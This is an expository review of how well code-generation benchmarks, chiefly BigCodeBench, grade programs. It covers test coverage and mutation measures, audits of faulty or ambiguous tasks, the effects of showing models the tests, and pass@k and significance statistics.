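Hamidi and colleagues distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program behaves differently from the correct one on the test's input. It detects the fault if its oracle also recognizes the faulty program's result as wrong. For a whole test suite, the two rates are:

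$$\text{triggering rate} = \frac{\text{faults that at least one test triggers}}{\text{all faults}}$$

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{faults that at least one test detects}}{\text{all faults}}$$

Suppose a model reads the version of `sales_per_product` with the inner join and writes a test with cocoa among the products, which triggers the fault. The model might assume that the program's output is right and write `assert "cocoa" not in result`. The wrong program passes this test, so the test triggers the fault without detecting it. With a correct oracle, the two rates would be the same.

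In the experiment, a model wrote a new pool of tests for each faulty program, about eight per program on BigCodeBench. The researchers then built small suites from each pool by drawing tests at random, keeping a test only if it raised branch coverage, and stopping when the suite covered as many branches as the whole pool. They repeated this 100 times for every fault, and did the same for statement coverage and mutation score.

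On BigCodeBench, the suites selected for branch coverage triggered between 23 and 81 percent of the faults, depending on which model had written the faulty programs, but detected fewer than 2 percent. Selecting for mutation score raised detection slightly, to at most 3 percent. Even the full pools of tests triggered 62 percent of the faults but detected only 4 percent, so the low detection rates were mostly due to the tests themselves rather than how the researchers selected them.

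| Model that wrote the faulty programs | Faults | Triggered (branch coverage) | Detected (branch coverage) | Detected (mutation score) | Detected (mutation score, new oracles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 845 | 81.4% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 608 | 43.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 744 | 28.6% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 912 | 43.4% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 7.4% |
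| Llama 3.3 70B | 816 | 22.6% | 1.8% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

The last column comes from an attempt to repair the oracles. Earlier research had shown that a model given a faulty program tends to write assertions that match the program's behavior, as in the cocoa example. Hamidi and colleagues therefore took the inputs that triggered faults, hid the program, and had a model write new assertions from the task description alone. For suites selected by mutation score, detection on BigCodeBench rose for all five models, but it exceeded 8 percent only for GPT-5-mini's faults. For suites selected by branch or statement coverage, detection did not rise. The researchers explain that new assertions don't change which lines a test executes. Since detection depends on the assertions, this explains why coverage stayed the same but not why detection did.

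None of the three measures was consistently best across the four benchmarks. Suites selected for branch coverage triggered 38.9 percent of faults on average, compared with 32.9 percent for statement coverage and 32.2 percent for mutation score. On BigCodeBench, suites selected for mutation score triggered more faults than those selected for branch coverage for three of the five models, but the effects were small. A tester who used any of the measures to decide which tests to examine first would have done little better than by choosing at random.

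These results don't measure BigCodeBench's own tests, so the detection rates don't estimate how many wrong programs the benchmark catches. Its creators wrote the assertions for the reference solution before any submitted program existed, so the assertions could not copy a submission's mistake, though they could still check too little. The triggering rates are more relevant because they show that tests can execute as much of a program as a whole pool of tests does and still lack the input that exposes its fault. However, these rates also apply only to tests written by models and to hard faults.

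Another difficulty is that Hamidi and colleagues count any program that behaves differently from the reference solution as faulty, including programs that models wrote from deliberately defective prompts. A program that makes a sensible guess about a missing requirement therefore counts as faulty if the reference solution does something else, but accepting that program should not count against a test suite.

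### Measurements of benchmarks' own tests

In *Evaluating the Test Adequacy of Benchmarks for LLMs on Code Generation* (2025), Liu, Sun and colleagues used statement coverage, branch coverage and mutation testing to examine the tests supplied with benchmarks. Hamidi and colleagues say that the study covered two of their four benchmarks and that the supplied tests were not rigorous enough to expose faulty programs, so they generated extra tests instead of relying on the existing ones. They don't name the two benchmarks, so their summary doesn't establish how good BigCodeBench's tests are. However, Elasky and colleagues found weak tests when they reviewed BigCodeBench itself.

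In 2023, the EvalPlus project extended the HumanEval test suites to about 80 times their original size and ran 26 models on the result, HumanEval+. It generated inputs by combining suggestions from a language model with mutation, which here means small changes to test inputs rather than to programs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports that the extra tests for HumanEval and MBPP substantially lowered measured correctness. Many programs that had counted as correct were therefore wrong, but the original tests had no input that exposed the errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* also criticizes HumanEval and LiveCodeBench because their suites often contain only a few tests that resemble each other.

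EvalPlus could test HumanEval solutions more thoroughly because most HumanEval functions take and return simple values, so a tool can generate thousands of inputs and compare each answer with the reference solution's. This is often harder for library benchmarks. In BigCodeBench, a useful new input may be a folder of files or a reply from a website, and the result may be a chart that can differ in harmless ways. Adding tests improves such a benchmark only if someone first decides which differences matter.

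Benchmark creators can at least report more than coverage. *PROBE* (2026), which takes its problems from two programming-contest websites, ran its tests on three correct programs for each problem and reports averages of 97.1 percent for line coverage, 94.1 percent for branch coverage and 88.6 percent for mutation score. Using three programs makes the result depend less on how one author wrote the solution, and the mutation score shows that the tests miss about one in nine inserted faults, or mutants. The share missed can be much larger in full software projects, where the original tests in *LoLBench* (2026) detected only 61 percent of mutants. For BigCodeBench, a mutation score would be most informative if some of the mutants replaced library arguments with other valid ones, for example by changing a left join to an inner join.

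### Whether higher coverage goes with better tests

Low coverage is still a clear sign of missing tests, because a test can't detect a fault in a line that it never executes. It is less clear whether a suite with higher coverage usually catches more bugs than one with lower coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) found that much of the apparent link came from suite size, because larger suites tend to have higher coverage and also to catch more faults. Among suites with the same number of tests, the link was much weaker.

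Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated this analysis with tests written by language models. They used buggy and corrected versions of 318 Java methods from 17 open-source projects. Eleven models, some run both with and without step-by-step reasoning, wrote 101,123 tests for these methods. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

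Models whose tests had higher branch coverage on average also had higher mutation scores, with a correlation of 0.82, or 0.78 when each suite was limited to ten tests. But among suites by the same model, the correlation was mostly below 0.2. Results for real bugs were similar when models wrote their tests from the corrected code, with correlations within a single model typically below 0.2. When models wrote tests from code that might contain the bug, coverage did not reliably indicate how well the tests detected bugs.

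Coverage can therefore help show which models tend to write better tests, but it is little help in identifying which of one model's suites are strong. Zhao and colleagues studied Java methods and had only 13 data points for comparing models, so their results may not transfer directly to Python benchmarks. If average coverage on BigCodeBench is 99 percent, nearly all its tasks must be at or close to 100, which makes coverage too uniform to identify the tasks with weak tests.

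Average coverage can also leave out test suites that don't work at all. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), DeepSeek's suites reached close to 100 percent line coverage when they ran, but they didn't run properly for 75 to 93 percent of the classes. This is less of a concern for BigCodeBench, because its creators ran the tests on the reference solutions.

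### Coverage of the prompt

A program can't have a branch for a requirement that its author forgot. If the tests omit the same requirement, coverage can reach 100 percent without revealing the omission. Sion and April found a related problem with coding agents that test their own work. The agents' programs were correct, but their tests missed some of the 46 faults that the researchers inserted afterwards. A second agent, which worked independently using the specification, detected more of them. In BigCodeBench, the reference solutions and the tests came from the same collaboration between GPT-4 and human experts, so both could omit the same requirement.

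Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, therefore propose to measure how much of the prompt the tests cover. They illustrate the idea with a HumanEval task. The function has to average the whole numbers from `n` to `m`, round the result and convert it to binary, but return -1 if `n` is greater than `m`. A program like this one omits the last rule:

```python
def rounded_avg(n, m):
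    numbers = range(n, m + 1)
    mean = sum(numbers) / (m - n + 1)
    return bin(round(mean))
```

A single test with the numbers 1 and 5 executes every line. A test with 7 and 5 reveals the mistake, because the program returns a binary zero instead of -1. But it executes no additional line, so by the standard of statement coverage it is redundant. Prompt coverage would give it credit:

$$\text{prompt coverage} = \frac{\text{requirements in the prompt that at least one test covers}}{\text{all requirements in the prompt}}$$

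To calculate this, the researchers first use a parser to split the prompt into separate requirements. An open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder or Gemma3, then reads the prompt with one test and estimates how likely the test is to follow from the prompt. The researchers repeat this step while artificially increasing the model's attention to one requirement. If the estimate clearly rises, they conclude that the test covers that requirement.

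An experiment compared prompt coverage with code coverage on 88 HumanEval tasks and 68 LiveCodeBench tasks, each with a faulty program that had passed an initial set of tests. GPT-4.1-nano then wrote more tests, given either the faulty program with the unexecuted lines marked or the prompt with the uncovered requirements marked. The tests based on code coverage detected 18.2 percent of the HumanEval faults and 23.5 percent of the LiveCodeBench faults, while those based on prompt coverage detected 48.9 and 57.4 percent.

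The improvement may not come entirely from the new measure. A model that works from a faulty program can copy the program's mistakes into its assertions, as in the experiment by Hamidi and colleagues. This is less likely when the model works from the prompt. A fairer comparison would add a third condition, in which the model sees the prompt without any marks. Code coverage was also still useful, since tests guided by it detected four faults in HumanEval and five in LiveCodeBench that the other tests missed.

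Tambon and colleagues did not test BigCodeBench, and they caution that a model's attention may not reflect how it reasons about a requirement. Even a perfect version of their measure would only find requirements that have no test, so it would miss tests for behavior that no requirement mentions, such as the file URL tests in task 1137.

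## Where instructions and tests disagree

In task 1137, a program that accepts an ordinary file path does what the prompt asks, but it fails because the tests supply file URLs. The prompt is underspecified because it allows more than one reasonable reading, and the test is overspecific because it rejects programs that follow the instruction. A weak test has the opposite problem and accepts programs that don't follow the instruction.

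A single test can cause both errors. Suppose the instruction is to save the shop's total sales for each month in a CSV file, a table stored as plain text, and this is the only test:

```python
def test_monthly_file():
    sales = pd.DataFrame({"month": ["2026-01", "2026-02"],
                          "amount": [10, 5]})
    save_totals(sales, "out.csv")
    result = pd.read_csv("out.csv")
    assert list(result.columns) == ["month", "total"]
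    assert list(result["total"]) == [10, 5]
```

A correct program that names the second column `amount` fails, although the instruction doesn't specify column names. A program that saves each month's largest sale instead of the total passes if it uses the column name the test checks for, because each month in the test has only one sale. Over a whole benchmark, scores lost to overspecific checks can partly cancel out scores gained from weak ones, so a plausible average doesn't show that each program was graded correctly.

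### The BigCodeBench+ audit

Elasky and colleagues audited all of BigCodeBench after a disappointing experiment with debates between language models. In these debates, one model proposes a program, a second criticizes it, and a weaker third model judges whether it is correct. The benchmark's tests serve as the answer key. Judges who had followed a debate accepted 90 percent of the programs that failed the tests, while judges who saw only the program accepted 30 percent. The researchers traced the difference to faulty task descriptions and tests. They call their corrected edition BigCodeBench+.

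Language models did most of the auditing. For each task, a model read the description, the tests, the reference solution and the transcript of a debate, including both debaters' programs and test results. It decided whether the task was fair and listed any faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast Google model, handled most tasks, and two larger models took over when its output was unusable. The system automatically closed clear cases in which the model reported high confidence. The rest were reviewed again, partly by models, and people looked at the cases that remained unclear. The researchers ran every new test against the reference solution and rejected any that the solution failed.

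The models flagged 646 of the 1,140 tasks, or 57 percent. A task could have several faults:

| Fault | Count | Likely grading error |
|---|---|---|
| The description allows two or more reasonable readings | 552 | A correct program fails |
| A test crashes or requires an impossible result | 358 | A correct program fails |
| The tests accept a trivial program | 243 | A wrong program passes |
| The description contradicts itself or misstates inputs or outputs | 72 | A correct program fails |
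| The description gives away the implementation | 6 | The task is too easy |

These add up to 1,231 faults, almost two per flagged task. The models rated 927 as major, meaning they could change a verdict, and 304 as minor, meaning they could only confuse a reader.

A later review of the 494 tasks that had seemed fair led to changes in another 122, usually because their tests accepted trivial programs. In total, the researchers revised 768 tasks, left 368 unchanged and excluded four because their descriptions could be read in two ways and no small edit could fix that. One of the four is task 1040, the web server that none of the five models in Ben Sghaier and colleagues' study could build. The models may have failed because the task had no single right answer, rather than because it was very hard.

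### Four faulty tasks

Task 120 asks for a series of random dates between a start date and an end date. The description gives the length of the series as the number of days in the range and says that both end dates are included. From January 1 to January 10, that makes ten days. The test calculates the length by subtraction:

```python
(date(2026, 1, 10) - date(2026, 1, 1)).days   # 9
```

Subtracting one date from another gives one fewer than the number of calendar days, counting both endpoints. Both debaters returned ten dates, and the judge accepted their programs, but the tests rejected them. Elasky and colleagues changed the description instead of the test, defining the length by the same subtraction. This keeps the reference solution valid but makes a natural request odd, so passing the revised task shows that a model can follow an unusual definition.

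The description of task 258 requires the function to read a constant called `DATA`, which the prompt defines outside the function. The test file uses `DATA` without defining or importing it, so the first test stops with an error before it can check anything. One debater defined the constant again inside its function and the other followed the description, but both failed. Adding the definition to the test file solves the problem.

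Whether every program fails this test, as Elasky and colleagues write, depends on how the grader combines the program with the tests. If the grader puts both in one file and the program starts with the constant from the prompt, the test can access that constant. Two laboratories that use different graders could therefore get different results for the same program.

Task 664 has an ambiguous description and an overly strict test. It asks for a plot of monthly sales for several products, with shading to show the standard deviation. The description doesn't specify whether to shade a band around each product's line or a single band around the average of all products, but the tests require one for each product. One debater drew a single band and failed. The other drew a band for each product and passed that check, but failed the strict test, which checks the tick marks on the horizontal axis.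 The researchers had to repair both the description and the test before a correct program could pass.

In task 939, the test expects three files with the same name. Both debaters' programs gave the files different names, so they lost no data but failed the test. The reference solution presumably overwrites the files and loses data, but passes because it reports the same name three times.

### How reliable the audit is

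Anyone who knows Python can check these four faults, which makes them more convincing than the totals, for which the evidence is thin. To check the evaluator, Elasky and colleagues gave five debate transcripts to another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and its judgments of whether the task was fair matched the evaluator's in all five. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 57 percent. They describe the check as informal, and it compares the evaluator with another model rather than with a person. Both models might label descriptions ambiguous too readily, especially after reading a debate in which one side argues that the tests are wrong.

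The audit found nine of ten bugs that users had already reported, which is somewhat better evidence. But flagging 57 percent of tasks at random would still find about six of them. The comparison also doesn't measure false alarms, since a list of known bugs can't show how many of the other flagged tasks were sound.

The evaluator also missed faults, at least by the standard of the later review, which revised or excluded 126 of the 494 tasks the evaluator had rated as fair. The 57 percent figure could therefore be too high or too low, but it does show that ambiguity and faulty tests are common enough to matter.

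The count of weak tests does not measure grading errors, because a test suite that accepts a trivial program causes an error only if a model submits a wrong program that passes. *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, which asks models to repair faulty programs, provides some evidence on how often this happens. Experienced programmers checked 100 repairs that had passed the tests, and the paper concludes that passing was a reliable sign of correctness. In a separate check on LiveCodeBench tasks, the programmers rejected only 4 of 216 repairs that passed the tests but differed from the known correct program.

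However, a repair starts from a program that is nearly right, which leaves less room for new mistakes than writing one from scratch. For programs that models wrote themselves, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* cites an error rate of 6.5 percent among 101 LiveCodeBench examples. Neither LiveCodeBench figure applies directly to BigCodeBench, where a chart or a folder of files can be wrong in ways that a test doesn't check.

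### Why estimates range from 2 to 57 percent

Other researchers removed far fewer tasks. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, studied programs that use nonexistent library features. To see whether faulty tasks had distorted their results, they removed about 70 tasks (6.1 percent of BigCodeBench) that had unclear input or output requirements or errors in their tests.

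They found these tasks by examining a sample of failures. From each of three benchmarks, they took 200 programs that had crashed with errors typical of invented library features, such as a call to a missing function. Two people labelled a third of the cases to check that they agreed. The BigCodeBench sample included programs from four models, and the causes were as follows:

| Cause of the crash | Share of BigCodeBench sample |
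|---|---|
| The model mishandled data types or the order of operations | 34.2% |
| The required output was unclear | 26.6% |
| The test accepted only one of several valid ways to use a library | 11.6% |
| The required input was unclear | 7.5% |
| The program's logic did not fit the data | 7.5% |
| The test itself contained an error | 6.5% |
| The model misused or invented a library feature | 6.0% |

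The benchmark, rather than the model, caused more than half of these cases. In a typical one, the prompt used the word "dataset" and models wrote code for a pandas table, but the tests supplied a NumPy array. In other cases, a test checked for a chart's title through one Matplotlib function, but the program had set it in another valid way.

The difference between "more than half" and 6.1 percent comes from what Miranda-Pena and colleagues counted. Unclear inputs and outputs and test errors explain about 81 of the 200 cases in their sample. Some tasks probably appeared more than once because the programs came from several models, which would explain why the 81 cases involve only about 70 tasks. The researchers removed these 70 tasks, or 6.1 percent, from the benchmark of 1,140, but did not check the rest for similar faults. Even if every case in the sample had come from a different faulty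 task, they could have removed at most 200 tasks, or 17.5 percent.

Their method also could not find some of the faults that Elasky and colleagues counted. It sampled only failures with a certain kind of crash, so it would miss a program that fails task 120 by returning ten dates instead of nine. It would miss weak tests too, because these let incorrect programs pass.

An even narrower definition, which counts only tasks whose reference solutions fail the supplied tests, gives a lower figure of 26. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, removed these tasks before turning BigCodeBench into a set of repair exercises by putting bugs into correct programs. The count excludes tasks with ambiguous descriptions or overspecific tests if the reference solution passes. It may also depend partly on the installed library versions.

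| Source | What counts as a fault | How the researchers looked for it | Share of BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Any ambiguity, faulty test or weak test | Models read every task | 57% |
| Miranda-Pena and colleagues | Unclear input or output, or an error in the tests | People examined 200 crashed programs | 6.1% |
| Choi and colleagues | The reference solution fails its own tests | The researchers ran the reference solutions | 2.3% |

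The three figures are therefore compatible. The lowest is close to a count of definite faults, while the highest includes many faults that may never affect a grade. None of them is an estimate of how many verdicts are wrong.

Ambiguity can also be defined by what models do. *TestJack* (2026) counts a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt does not state it and most models that pass the official tests skip it. By this standard, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, are underspecified. The DeepSWE team wrote and reviewed the prompts itself, so the problem is not limited to BigCodeBench.

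Miranda-Pena and colleagues also compared their results before and after removing the faulty tasks. The rankings were almost identical in two of their three experiments, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, where 1 means the same order. In the third, on repairing programs, the correlation was 0.88. They concluded that the faulty tasks had not affected their results.

This is reassuring for their study, but it doesn't show whether BigCodeBench ranks models correctly. The comparison measured invented library features, not the share of tasks solved. Most scores also can't change much when only 6 percent of the tasks are removed, and any undiscovered faults were present in both versions. A much larger revision like BigCodeBench+ could have a different effect.

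### Why six models failed the same tasks

If faulty tasks are common, there should be some that no model can solve, however capable. Sharifloo and colleagues tested six models on the 148 tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard and found 76 (51 percent) that none of them solved and only 14 that all six solved. On LiveCodeBench, whose reference solutions are longer and more complex, the same models left 20 percent of the tasks unsolved. Each model had one attempt per task and received the shorter Instruct prompt.

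The researchers read the programs and failed tests for the 76 tasks and identified four patterns:

| Pattern | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The approach is right, but the algorithm is flawed or incomplete | 35 |
| The algorithm is right, but the output has the wrong format | 32 |
| The program mishandles an unusual case | 27 |
| The model treats the task as a different, usually more familiar, problem | 24 |

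The numbers add up to more than 76 because the models' programs could fail the same task in different ways. Format mistakes are much more common here than on LiveCodeBench, where Sharifloo and colleagues found them in only 10 of the 35 tasks that defeated every model. This could be because models handle library output carelessly or because the tests require a format that the prompt leaves out. In one of the researchers' examples, models chose reasonable column names for a CSV file, but the tests required different ones.

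The four patterns assume the tests are correct, so they don't show whether the model or the benchmark was at fault in a given failure. Task 945 asks for a forecast of future sales from a generated series. Sharifloo and colleagues use it as their example of an incomplete algorithm, because the models' programs did not handle sales that both rise and fall. But Ben Sghaier and colleagues list it among the tasks with faulty tests, citing errors in how the tests substitute input.

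Task 964 is similarly hard to classify. The function must convert the files in a source folder to CSV and save them in another folder. All six models converted only the files directly inside the source folder, but one test included a subfolder. Sharifloo and colleagues call this a mishandled unusual case. That is fair if the prompt asks for subfolders, but their summary of the task mentions only a source folder, and a user might well want the program to ignore subfolders.

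The rankings of individual models are another sign of the problem. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, failed 101 tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard, the fewest of the six models, while Claude Sonnet 4 failed 109. Claude did much better than Llama on the other benchmarks. It failed 2 HumanEval tasks to Llama's 32, and 54 of the 175 LiveCodeBench tasks to Llama's 100.

Most of Llama's advantage came from tasks that no other model solved. Fifteen of the 148 tasks were each solved by only one model, which was Llama for eight of them and Claude for two. Sharifloo and colleagues examined tasks that Llama had solved and other models had failed, and found that Llama had often read the prompt simply or literally. The stronger models had followed common programming practice or added sensible assumptions that the tests did not allow.

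In task 147, for example, the program has to go through a range of network addresses. By convention, the first and last address in a range are reserved for the network itself and for messages to every device, so programmers usually skip them. Python's `ipaddress` module supports both choices:

```python
network = ipaddress.ip_network("192.168.0.0/24")
len(list(network))           # 256, every address
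len(list(network.hosts()))   # 254, without the two reserved ones
```

Claude skipped the reserved addresses and failed. Llama included them and passed. The benchmark is not obviously wrong here. Read literally, the prompt requires going through every address, so a program that leaves out two has not followed it, even if an experienced network engineer would also leave them out. Task 1137 is different, because an ordinary file path fits the literal meaning of "local file".

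Literal reading therefore explains part of Llama's result, but Sharifloo and colleagues don't say how much. The gap is only eight tasks and each model had a single attempt, so chance may also have contributed. The comparison does show that a model can score higher on BigCodeBench-Hard by matching the tests' assumptions more closely, without programming better.

### What models gain from seeing the tests

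The experiment in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues showed five models the tests for BigCodeBench-Hard helps to estimate how much the prompts leave out. It used the Instruct prompts and also included a condition with about half the tests. In each condition, a program had to pass the complete test suite. These are the shares of tasks that the models solved at the first attempt:

| Model | No tests | Half the tests | All tests | All tests, told not to use them |
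|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 24.3% | 41.2% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Phi-4 | 23.6% | 42.6% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 17.6% | 29.7% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 15.5% | 29.1% | 37.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4% | 39.5% | 49.2% | 52.4% |

Every model solved more tasks in one attempt with the tests than in five without them, so the extra attempts did not make up for the missing information.

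The higher scores have two main explanations. The tests may supply requirements that the prompt should have contained, so that the original scores understate what the models can do, or the models may fit their programs to the particular tests, which would make the higher scores an overstatement.

The results with half the tests support the first explanation. For every model, seeing half the tests produced between 60 and 64 percent of the gain from seeing all of them, even though the program also had to pass the hidden half. A program that stored the answers to the visible tests would fail the hidden ones, so the visible tests must have contained information that applied more widely, such as the form of a file address or the structure of an argument. In task 765, for example, models used the tests to work out how to handle dictionary parameters.

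Experiments also show that models solve fewer tasks when the instructions are unclear. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite HumanEval and MBPP descriptions to be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. The rewritten descriptions lowered the share of tasks solved by 20 to 40 percentage points across models. One incomplete description asks for a function that calculates the volume of a prism but no longer says that the prism is triangular. The model being tested wrote a program that expects the area of the base as an input, so it could not be used as intended.

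Visible tests raised scores on BigCodeBench-Hard by a similar amount, 20 to 31 points. The match may be a coincidence because the tasks and models differ, but unclear instructions alone can evidently have an effect this large. Larbi and colleagues also found that models could not reliably distinguish clear descriptions from unclear ones, so a model is unlikely to detect when it is guessing.

In *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026) tried to write out the missing information. They gave four models ten attempts at each task in BigCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each model failed all ten attempts on between 425 and 489 BigCodeBench tasks. The researchers then showed the models the error messages from the failed tests and let them revise their programs up to five times. Across the three benchmarks, these revisions solved about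 40 percent of the tasks that a model had always failed.

For these tasks, the model rewrote the original prompt so that it would lead to a correct program without any error messages. Midolo and colleagues compared the two versions by hand and found that the successful changes mostly specified the format of inputs and outputs, stated conditions that must hold before or after the function runs, added examples or removed ambiguities. For example, the model added instructions for writing negative numbers to an MBPP prompt for a number in binary form.

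This shows that a better description can often replace the tests, but not that the original description was unreasonable. The models could see the test errors and a passing program when they rewrote the prompts, so they could include details that only the tests required. For example, the tests for task 15 require the exact wording of an error message, which a user might never think to specify because any clear message would be acceptable.

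Some solutions also show models fitting their code to visible tests, as when a model copied the empty dictionary in task 985. In task 310, Qwen2.5-Coder copied a test's use of `zip`, a Python function that pairs up items from several lists, and applied it incorrectly. Phi-4 solved the same task in every condition, but with visible tests it wrote a single block of code or one helper function instead of four reusable functions.

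But the copying in tasks 985 and 310 made programs fail, so it can't explain why scores rose. Across the benchmark, Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that when models were given all the tests, they passed between 213 and 230 of the 854 individual tests that they had previously failed, and failed between 32 and 49 that they had previously passed. They note that BigCodeBench's tests are often more precise than its descriptions, and they did not see models exploit weak tests.

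Missing information therefore seems to explain more of the gain than narrow fitting does, at least for these small and mid-sized models. The experiment can't show exactly how much each contributed, because visible tests can help a model even when the description is complete. The researchers also examined just over 30 tasks by hand, which they chose because the programs had changed a lot. A cleaner experiment would show models some tests, then grade their programs on new tests that an independent author had written from the description alone.

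### Regrading the same programs

*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 185 Python tasks, comes closer to this arrangement because it separates the tests that models can see from those that decide the grade. Each model could revise a program that failed the visible tests once. Revision raised the share of tasks that passed the hidden tests by at most 3.8 percentage points. For GPT-4o-mini, it fixed four programs that had failed the hidden tests and broke three that had passed them. Models can make a program worse while trying to satisfy the tests they see, although these numbers are very small.

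The benchmark's creators also measured how much faulty tasks affect grades. Before scoring any model, an author who had not written the tasks tried to break each reference solution, looked for tests of unstated behavior, and wrote wrong programs to see whether they passed. This author had to reproduce every fault before recording it. Of the 138 tasks with detailed records, 87 had at least one fault. Of these, 59 had weak tests, 28 had tests that required behavior the description did not mention, and 7 had a reference solution that failed or contradicted its own tests.

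CodeAssay's total of 63 percent is close to BigCodeBench's 57 percent, but the most common fault was weak tests in CodeAssay and unclear descriptions in BigCodeBench. Part of the difference probably comes from how the faults were found. A person who writes wrong programs is likely to find weak tests, whereas a model given a debate between two programmers is likely to detect different interpretations.

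After repairing the tasks, Siddeeq and colleagues graded the same 1,890 programs with both the old and the new tests. The verdict changed for 170 programs, or 9 percent. Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

The two errors almost balanced, so the average score rose only from 91.0 to 91.2 percent. But with the standard prompt, the gap between the best and worst model grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. One likely reason is that weak tests help weaker models most, since those models write more wrong programs, while overspecific tests lower the scores of models whose programs are correct. Faulty tests can therefore make models look more alike than they are, even if the average seems right.

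In CodeAssay, nearly two-thirds of the examined tasks had a fault, but correcting the tests changed only one verdict in eleven. The benchmark examined in the BigCodeBench+ audit could therefore still grade most programs correctly, even though 57 percent of its tasks have flaws.

The share of wrong verdicts in BigCodeBench could still be higher than 9 percent. Only one CodeAssay task needs a third-party package, so CodeAssay has few of the charts and library-specific return types that make tests hard to write. More importantly, the models wrote all 1,890 programs from the corrected descriptions. The comparison therefore leaves out programs that would have failed because a model misread an unclear prompt, and unclear descriptions are the most common fault in BigCodeBench. To measure the effect of unclear descriptions, researchers would have to give the same models both the original and the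 revised prompts, then grade each set of programs with the matching tests.

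## What a pass rate and a ranking mean

A BigCodeBench score is normally a pass rate, the share of tasks for which a model's program passes the whole test suite. Faulty tasks can make the score misleading. The score also depends on how many programs the model wrote per task, how the researchers ran them, and whether the model had seen the tasks during training.

### One answer, several samples and every attempt

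A language model writes a program one piece at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. If it always takes the most likely piece, it produces the greedy answer, which is nearly the same on every run. If it draws each piece at random according to the probabilities, it can write a different program, called a sample, each time. A greedy run gives one pass or fail per task, while several samples also show how often the model succeeds.

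The usual measure for several samples is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. Chen and colleagues used it for HumanEval. Researchers have the model write n programs for a task, count the number c that pass, and calculate:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@k for a task is 1 minus a fraction. The denominator is the number of ways to choose k programs from the n the model wrote, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. Suppose a model writes 10 programs and 3 pass. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10, and 21 of these contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. The benchmark score is the average pass@k over all tasks.

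A simpler method would take the success rate of 30 percent and calculate 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.832. This method gives results that are too low on average, because 3 out of 10 is only an estimate of the true success rate, and the errors in such estimates don't cancel out after raising the failure rate to the fifth power.

Someone who needs a model to succeed every time wants a different number, the chance that all k programs pass. The formula for this is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. The measures can differ widely for the same 10 programs:

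| Programs that pass | One program passes (pass@1) | At least one of five passes (pass@5) | All five pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.917 | 0 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.50 |

A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which program is correct. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a study of models that run in limited memory, generated 50 programs per BigCodeBench task. With the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, at least one program was correct for 75.6 percent of tasks. Choosing a program by running public tests produced a correct one for 64.7 percent of tasks. Choosing with CodeT, which relies on tests written by a model, did so for only 49.7 percent.

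The share of tasks with at least one correct program in fifty attempts stayed within 1.5 percentage points from the 3-billion to the 32-billion version, so this measure shows little of the difference between a small model and a large one. About a quarter of the tasks remained unsolved at every size. This could be because some tests reject correct programs, or because the models, which belong to one family, share the same weaknesses.

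### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that its creators could have written, and a different selection would have produced a somewhat different score. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 30 percent on the 148 tasks of BigCodeBench-Hard has a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points. A score of 50 percent on all 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks has a margin of about ±3 points.

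The formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones. This approximation is rough for the full benchmark and worse for BigCodeBench-Hard, because its tasks were chosen from those that earlier models had failed.

The margin of error also leaves out faults in the tasks themselves. An overspecific test rejects the same correct program every time, so a larger benchmark with the same kinds of faults would have a smaller margin but the same bias. When Siddeeq and colleagues repaired the tests of CodeAssay, the average score barely moved, but the gap between the best and worst model doubled, which no margin of error calculated from the original scores would have predicted.

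### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Two models' margins of error can overlap even when one model is clearly better. Comparing the margins treats the two scores as independent, but both models attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired test uses only the tasks that one model passed and the other failed, because the remaining tasks don't distinguish the models.

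The standard choice is McNemar's test. Let a be the number of tasks that only the first model solved and b the number that only the second solved. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(a,b)}\binom{a+b}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{a+b}$$

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

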